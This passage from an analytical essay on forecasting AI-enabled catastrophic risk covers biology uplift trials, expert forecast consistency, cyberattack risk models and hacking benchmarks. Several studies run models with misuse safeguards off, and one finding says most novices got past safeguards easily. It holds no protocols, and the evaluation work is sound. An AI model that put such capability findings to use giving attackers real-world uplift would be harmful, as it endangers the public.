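One person could consistently hold both risk figures only if they thought a pass was unlikely. The bound derived earlier, P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E), allows a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% only if the chance of a pass was at most 20%. Someone who expected the pass after 2030 might well have given it a 10% chance by early 2026. Their risk forecast without a pass would then have to be about 0.17%, and half of their overall 0.3% would come from the possibility of an early pass. That is a lot of risk to attach to a written test, but it is not absurd, because a pass so far ahead of schedule would also suggest that AI would be much more capable by 2028.

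The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which is lower than the 1.5% if AI passed the written test. If the test matters only as a sign that AI can give non-experts this ability, the forecast after a pass should be a weighted average of the forecasts with and without the ability, so it cannot exceed 1.25%. The experts may have thought that a pass also meant more help for trained biologists, or the small difference may be noise in the medians. Either way, they seem to have treated a high score as nearly equivalent to the real-world ability.

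### What the companies' tests covered

Virologists average 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own areas, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), and METR (2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of them. A model can therefore outscore most experts while getting most of the questions wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. SecureBio, which created the test, calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question" in its *2025 in Review*.

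Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about the biological risks of their models. They knew of no published biological risk evaluations from four of the companies. Among the other four, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had nearly saturated two of the three most common sets, but not the Virology Capabilities Test, which Ho and Berg also considered much more informative. Of the other two, one consists largely of textbook-style questions about hazardous subjects. Part of the second tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

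The remaining evaluations were hard to interpret because the companies described them so briefly. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which makes sense only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, no company tested hands-on laboratory skill, and any testing of whether an attacker could get access to a laboratory was minimal.

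Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests would be reassuring, but that a high score is ambiguous. They still agreed with Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model would help amateurs. These views are consistent, because a modest probability of very large harm can justify precautions even if the evidence is too weak to justify multiplying a forecast by five. A forecaster should therefore not treat a company's new safeguards as proof of danger. Many people in the AI Digest's 2025 survey underestimated how readily OpenAI would raise its own biological risk rating.

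### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, watched beginners work to find out whether AI helped them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests switched off.

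Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in biology. The researchers told them what to achieve and left them to work out how. There were five tasks, and the main measure of success was completing the three core ones, which together stand in for making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

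Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant difference.

The AI group did better on other measures. On cell culture, the core task that most people managed, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

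The main result is weaker evidence than it appears because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Counts of 4 in 77 and 5 in 76 are about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles the odds of success as if it has no effect, using the base rate of success that best fits the data under each hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.16, which would lower a 50% forecast to 14%. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do, but a moderate benefit remains quite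 possible.

Some of the trial's conditions made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, and others made it harder. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and might be more motivated than a paid volunteer.

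### Large gains on computer-based tasks

A second 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found that AI helped novices a great deal. The novices answered questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, each typically did one longer task, either with AI or with only the internet.

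AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

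Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Zhang and colleagues' result and the laboratory trial's. Even the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval is a 2.4-fold rise in accuracy, close to the high end of the trial's interval for its main result. But the studies measured different things, so both results can be right.

In the computer-based study, a novice could succeed by passing on the model's answer. Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, for example, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. The study therefore shows mostly that AI systems can answer the questions and that novices can get some of those answers from them. In the laboratory, participants also had to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something went wrong, and succeed at all three core tasks.

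The novices in the computer-based study also started with clear, expert-written questions, while participants in the trial had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Benchmarks don't measure this difficulty because their question writers already understand the problem. One result in the computer-based study fits this explanation. On a long virology task, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, and Zhang and colleagues think AI made no difference because every participant already had the key research paper. Errors in setting up that task make the comparison less reliable, but it suggests that much of AI's value lay in finding the relevant information.

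Participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

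How long the trial's result stays informative depends on why the AI group did no better. One possible explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task and cannot easily put into words. If so, improving the written advice will help them only a little, and higher benchmark scores should hardly change a forecast.

Another possible explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice. SecureBio and RAND found evidence of this when they analysed the participants' conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials in one of the core tasks. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the paper on the SecureBio and RAND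 analysis, reports that models from 2026 give accurate advice more often.

The pattern of results also suggests that tacit knowledge was not the main barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants did much worse on the other two core tasks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. This is SecureBio's argument, and as a pandemic-prevention group SecureBio is not neutral, but the trial's data support at least part of it.

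If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result applies mainly to the models of mid-2025. Scores on tests of practical advice would then be more useful for forecasting than they seemed after the trial, because they measure something that was holding beginners back. Only another trial with newer models can show how much of the barrier remains.

### Who predicted the trial best

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows each group's median forecast of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

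| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 respondents were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The 27% forecast was clearly too high. If each participant with AI had a 27% chance of succeeding, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur in about one in a million trials.

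Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but their lead over the other groups is uncertain. Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the respondents and recalculated the medians. The order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. In direct comparisons, the differences between superforecasters and all the experts were not statistically significant (p = 0.24 for the AI group and p = 0.73 for the internet group).

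The ranking of the forecasters also depends on whether they are judged on the success rates with and without AI or on the proportional benefit from AI. Virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but their median forecasts implied the smallest proportional benefit. That was closer to the result than the superforecasters' medians, which implied that AI would double the success rate. For a forecast of uplift, the proportional benefit matters at least as much as the two success rates.

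The superforecasters tended to expect little change. This habit made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate, but it may have helped them here because the tasks turned out to be harder than the trial's designers had planned. One trial is not enough to tell whether they did well because of this habit or because they understood how beginners use AI.

### A small change after the trial

The same people also forecast the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered theirs, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

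The split between respondents who lowered their forecasts and those who raised them is too uneven to be chance, but how far the median fell is less certain. Parry and colleagues give the starting median for all 77 respondents as 0.3% in the text and 0.2% in a footnote, and the change they report is no larger than this discrepancy.

A drop of one third would also be surprisingly large for one person's forecast. The trial tested beginners using the models of mid-2025, while the forecast covered every large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists. Even if the trial had proved that AI would never help beginners, it could have ruled out only the risk from beginners with AI. To go from 0.3% to 0.2%, a forecaster must have thought that this was at least a third of the total risk. The 30 people who didn't change their forecasts may have been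 closer to right.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would have changed the forecast. If 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it had succeeded in a 2026 repeat of the trial, respondents' median outbreak forecast would have risen to 0.7%. If half of participants had succeeded, it would have risen to 1.3%. But respondents considered such results unlikely. After learning the 2025 results, they expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Those forecasts look low if incorrect advice was a major barrier, since the advice has already improved.

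### Whether the expected update happened

The median expert on the first panel forecast 0.3% and expected to raise that to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. The second panel answered after o3 had done so, and its median forecast was also 0.3%. At first sight, forecasters did not make the update they had predicted.

But the institute questioned different people in the two studies, so the two medians cannot show that anyone failed to follow through on an earlier forecast. The first study's 0.3% and 1.5% are medians for experts alone, whereas superforecasters made up 39% of the second panel. The second panel's 15 most accurate forecasters, ten of them superforecasters, started with a median of only 0.18%, so the mix of people may have lowered the result a little. But the first study's superforecasters gave answers similar to its experts', so the mix is a weak explanation for a fivefold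 gap.

Medians can also break the rules of probability when every individual obeys them. The following three hypothetical forecasters are each consistent:

| Forecaster | Risk now | Chance of a pass | Risk after a pass | Risk without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| B | 0.2% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| C | 2% | 50% | 3% | 1% |
| Median | 0.3% | 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

One person could not consistently hold all the forecasts in the bottom row, because a 50% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes 0.75% to the overall risk, which is more than 0.3%. Nobody in this group would raise their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% after a pass. Forecaster A, whose current forecast is the median, would raise it only to 0.4%. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the first study is also a comparison of two medians, so it may not describe what a typical expert would do.

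Differences in wording make the gap harder to explain. The question in the first study covered epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while the one in the second also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second study's broader definition should produce a higher forecast.

Sampling error alone doesn't explain the gap either, at least in the second panel. The middle half of its forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. Interpolating between those figures gives the median a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.5%, well below 1.5%.

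New safeguards could account for some of the difference. In the first study, experts thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, two measures together would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The measures were better protection of AI models against misuse and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Anthropic had strengthened its protections by the time of the second survey, but TIME reported in July 2025 that no law yet required such screening. Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, although few of them used the model with Anthropic's new protections.

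The most likely explanation is that the 1.5% was too high. The second panel thought that a fivefold uplift among beginners in a real laboratory would raise the risk to only 0.7%, and a written test is weaker evidence than that. The two panels agreed much more closely about the risk from a given level of actual ability, so their main disagreement was about how much to infer from a test score. The first panel gave 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and the second gave 1.3% if half of the trial's participants completed the core tasks.

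A rough calculation shows why a forecast near 0.3% can be reasonable both before and after a pass. Suppose the yearly risk in 2028 is 1.25% if AI lets half of non-experts make a dangerous virus, and 0.2% if it does not. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance that AI will have that ability by 2028 would put the total risk at 0.25%. Suppose also that an early pass on the virology test is three times as likely if AI will have the ability by then as if it will not. The pass then raises the 5% to 14% and the total risk to 0.34%. The trial's result is weak evidence about the models of 2028, so it might be 0.7 times as likely if they will have the ability as if they will not. This lowers the 14% to 10% and the total risk to 0.30%.

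These inputs are guesses, but passing the benchmark would have to be far stronger evidence to justify a fivefold rise. Even if this forecaster were certain that AI would have the ability, their forecast could not exceed 1.25%. An expert who sincerely gave 1.5% in early 2025 and 0.3% later that year, with no other news to explain the fall, should admit the first figure was a mistake. According to TIME, the institute planned to question the original experts again, which would show how many of them had changed their forecasts as they said they would.

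## Cyberattack: turning a score into a probability of harm

The biology panels estimated the risk of an epidemic directly from a test result. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead divides a cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes each one. Cybersecurity suits this approach because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, experts can draw on decades of records of software flaws and break-ins. Biology panels mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Forecasters can also use the cybersecurity records to check whether harm rose when scores did.

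### One step of one attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe SaferAI's pilot study. In its scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The model of the attack has six steps:

1. The number of groups that attempt this kind of attack.
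2. The number of attempts each group makes in a year.
3. The probability that an attempt gets into the company's systems.
4. The probability that the group then develops and deploys working malware.
5. The probability that it goes on to achieve its aims.
6. The damage from a successful attack.

The pilot covered only step 4, which depends on coding skills that benchmarks already test. Cybersecurity experts looked at five Cybench tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in anywhere from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve, and estimated the chance that step 4 would succeed. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it in a small group and revise it. The researchers then fitted a curve through the estimates, which gives a probability for any difficulty in between.

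The chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts put it at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that saturates Cybench.

The estimates for the hardest tasks come from only five people. Nine experts attended and seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding what was asked. The instructions were also ambiguous. Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once.

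One discussion group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of skill at real malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For a task that had taken the fastest team 42 minutes, final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in the first group and from 27% to 28% in the second, which meant raising the forecast by 10 to 20 percentage points in the first group and by 2 or 3 in the second. More Cybench results could not resolve this disagreement, because the groups agreed about what the model could do in the test. Murray and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure real attack steps more directly instead of building more such puzzles.

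The 25% baseline is another weakness. It came from professional forecasters in a separate study, and the researchers gave it to the experts before they started. An expert who thought the true figure was 10% had to add the effect of AI to a number they did not believe. This matters because expected harm depends on the proportional rise, and ten extra percentage points multiply a 25% chance by 1.4 but a 10% chance by 2. The tasks also appeared in order of difficulty, and some experts said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task.

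### From one step to expected harm

To see how a rise at step 4 changes the total, we need numbers for the other five steps. In this table, the step 4 figures are the baseline and the upper ends of the pilot's two ranges, and we invented everything else.

| | Without AI | Models of the time | Model that saturates Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criminal groups | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2. Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
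| 3. Gets into the systems | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4. Malware works | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| 5. Achieves its aims | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6. Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $70 million | $130 million |

Without AI, the 500 attempts lead to 100 break-ins, 25 cases of working malware and 10 successful attacks. Because the success rates of the steps multiply, raising one of them raises expected damage by the same factor. A model that saturates Cybench would raise expected damage 1.6-fold at the bottom of the experts' range and 2.6-fold at the top. AI help matters most at steps where attackers usually fail. If a step already succeeds 90% of the time, perfect AI help adds only 11% to the damage.

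Small changes at every step also compound. If AI raised all six numbers by 20%, expected damage would triple to about $149 million. Errors compound too, so if each of the six numbers is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the estimate of expected damage is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5.

These figures assume that every group can use the model without safeguards. If only half could, expected damage with the strongest model would be $90 million instead of $130 million.

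Expected damage is also different from the probability of an attack. If an average of ten attacks succeed each year, at least one success in a given year is practically certain, with or without AI. For a rare kind of attack, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number per year. If λ is 0.02, the probability is 2%, and multiplying λ by 2.6 raises the probability to about 5%.

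*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a rise of similar size for a rare kind of attack, based on a survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that at least one attack by a data-destroying worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the hardest part of building a worm widely available. Because this assumes attackers already have that ability, a forecaster who has only a benchmark score should expect a smaller rise.

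### Nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each kind has its own Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on those that feed into it. Scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, feed into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

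For each number, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every number from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to estimate a year's damage. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible damage.

The work is slow because one scenario can require 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. Nine human experts therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

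Total risk was higher with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and significantly higher again with a model that saturates both benchmarks. The risk from amateur phishing rose the most with the models of late 2025. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging.

Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which left out rare, very expensive attacks. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $100,000 and the tenth costs $2 million, for an average of $290,000. Raising the typical cost to $110,000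 but leaving out the $2 million attacks would lower the estimated average to $110,000.

The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison because both the human experts and the language model estimated it. Their estimates of the probability of success differed by 6% on average. But the model's estimates of other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that the humans estimated was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes estimated a lower risk from an AI that could do a harder task, although its instructions said that such an AI could do all the easier tasks too. If the human experts are right, the totals for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

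Uncertainty grew with the level of AI ability in almost every scenario. All four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) contributed about equally, so knowing any one of them precisely would leave the total nearly as uncertain. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities of success, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This makes it harder to forecast harm from benchmark scores, because a hacking benchmark bears most directly on whether an attack step works, while how many people turn to crime, how often they attack and how much they can extort depend on human behaviour.

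The models also hold defences fixed and assume that attackers have full access to the AI. But a real rise in successful attacks would draw in more criminals and push companies to spend more on security. In the invented example, a 2.6-fold rise would become 5.2-fold if the number of groups doubled, then return to 2.6-fold if companies halved the rate of break-ins. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the models are more useful for showing where two people disagree.

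### The scores since then

The case of a saturated Cybench was hypothetical in both studies, but it arrived within months of the larger one. The best score had already reached 82% by the end of 2025, well above the median forecast. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it ran, in every one of ten attempts. The company no longer considers the benchmark informative about its leading models. Harder tests still separated them:

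| Test | What the agent has to do | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve competition puzzles | 100% on 35 of 40 tasks (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a whole operation from start to finish | 36.7% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| Zero Energy | Take over a simulated, well-secured network | Solved in every completed run (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

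Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the CyScenarioBench result and gives Mythos Preview's score as 29.2%. So a model with a perfect score on Cybench failed about seven in ten attempts at a complete operation. This supports the pilot's more cautious group, who doubted that results on separate puzzles reveal much about how a model handles a series of connected steps.

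Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, learned of only one minor flaw from it, along with four false alarms.

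In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI did not know whether the two models marked a one-off jump or a new, even faster trend.

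AISI's most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over by completing a long chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two of them and found that performance kept improving as the computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and the pace of progress surprised AISI,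 according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The Zero Energy result should change a forecast more than the perfect Cybench score did, because it surprised the people who built the test and bears directly on whether the ability works outside tidy puzzles. The earlier example assumed a 50% chance that the model's hacking ability worked against real networks, which put the chance of a serious attack within a year at 6%. If Zero Energy raises that 50% to 90%, the chance of a serious attack becomes 9.2%. One simulated network may not justify 90%, but even that large a change raises the final forecast by only about three percentage points, because an attack also depends on attackers and defenders.

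According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the ranges, now considers any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. SaferAI's estimates for late-2025 models need redoing for the same reason.

### The record for 2026

Vulnerability data from 2026 suggest that better scores don't lead to proportionally more harm. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded from January to mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, but the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

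AI may have helped attackers even if the share of flaws exploited stays steady, because the number exploited rises with the total. 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total, which was below 50,000, is fewer than 700. If defenders' searches had only added flaws that no attacker used, the number exploited would have stayed the same and the share would have fallen to about 0.7% or less.

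A rise in the number of exploited flaws may not mean more damage, because criminals may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against only one. The number could also rise without AI's help if security firms got better at noticing exploitation or attackers had more published flaws to choose from. If a forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI had substantially helped attackers in 2026, and a doubling of exploited flaws is twice as likely if AI helped as if it did not, the forecast should rise to 67%. Because the number could double for other reasons, the forecaster should probably not use a ratio much higher than two.

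### Why ability and harm can come apart

Defenders were the first to use the strongest model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly to companies and open-source projects that would use it to secure their own software, and offered them up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may reflect spending on the search rather than a better model, but attackers can no longer use any flaw that a company repairs in time. AISI also used AI models to find and fix weaknesses in its own cloud systems.

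A rise in recorded vulnerabilities can accompany either more harm or less, depending on whether the owners of vulnerable systems install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. Neither a benchmark nor a count of vulnerabilities measures whether they do.

Attackers also have reasons not to use their full abilities. In SaferAI's ransomware study, some experts argued that the main barrier to joining an established criminal network is not technical. One network demanded a deposit from new members, and a gang needs a reputation before victims will take its threats seriously. More frequent attacks increase the risk of attracting the police. Other experts thought AI would still allow far more attacks, because it could take over the most time-consuming technical work. If the first group is right, even a very capable model may have little effect on the number of attacks.

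Reporting delays make recent exploitation figures too low. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of flaws, but investigators have so far found only half of the exploited flaws among those recorded in the past three months. If 40,000 of 100,000 flaws are that recent, the measured share is 1.6% instead of 2%. The error grows when the number of new flaws is rising quickly, as it was in 2026. Victims also keep some attacks secret and never notice others.

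For these reasons, the records can quickly refute only predictions of large increases in damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses show no effect, its designers know they must review the model. A rise of 10%, one of the thresholds that *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* considers for triggering safeguards, would be much harder to see because ransom payments and repair costs vary widely from year to year.

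The 2026 figures also cover a period when most criminals could not freely use the best models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best hacking model with downloadable weights, was four months behind the leading closed models on short tasks and seven months behind on cyber ranges. Users can remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights. GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026, so if the seven-month gap holds, by about May 2027 anyone could download a model able to solve Zero Energy. The steady 1.4% therefore only weakly supports a low forecast for 2027.

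## Automated AI research: when direct observation arrives

Forecasters worry about automated AI research because it could bring every other dangerous capability forward at once. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a summary of a METR pilot study, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate compressed into months. Governments and companies would then have far less time to build defences. This case also has evidence from direct observation, which the biology and cyberattack cases lack, because in 2026 METR went inside a leading AI company and looked for the acceleration while it was still small.

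### A forecast that moved and one that did not

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and 20% of more than 40. Cotra also put a 10% chance on AI research being fully automated in 2026, with AI systems doing everything from ideas to implementation. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide interval. Cotra then expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it, but still put the chance of full automation at about 10%.

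The new starting point explains less than half of the first change. Growth from 5 hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of nearly six months. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 44 hours by the end of December. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double every three and a half months, and one noisy result hardly justifies such a large change in the rate.

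Cotra also cited METR's suite, which had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months. Long projects can also usually be divided into shorter ones, so if an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of agents might manage a much larger project, and the measured horizon could start to grow faster than any past trend. Cotra doubted that dividing projects this way would work completely, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months.

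Even so, the size of the change suggests that the January range was too narrow. If the January forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gives only about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. By the bound on updating, evidence can raise 1% to 50% only if the forecaster had given that evidence at most a 2% chance. The January pace implied about 7 hours in February, so a measurement of 12 hours was not that unlikely. Cotra was right to treat the January forecast as a mistake.

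The 10% chance of full automation was also hard to reconcile with the January range, which gave a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours. An AI system that could do all AI research would presumably have a horizon far above that, so full automation would have to happen in at least half of those cases. If it required a horizon above 100 hours, a 10% chance of full automation would be inconsistent with a 1% chance of passing 100. The March forecast removed this conflict. It gave at least even odds of passing 100 hours, so full automation needs to happen in no more than a fifth of those cases.

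Changing the first number but keeping the second was consistent, because the error was in the first. Cotra had also begun to doubt the 10% after other forecasters called it a bit high, but returned to it after the February result. The remaining obstacle was research judgment and creativity, which a time horizon on software tasks hardly measures. Cotra thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

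By November, the newest models could finish tasks about a working week long on METR's longer suite. The 24-hour figure therefore looks too low and the 100-hour figure remains uncertain, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

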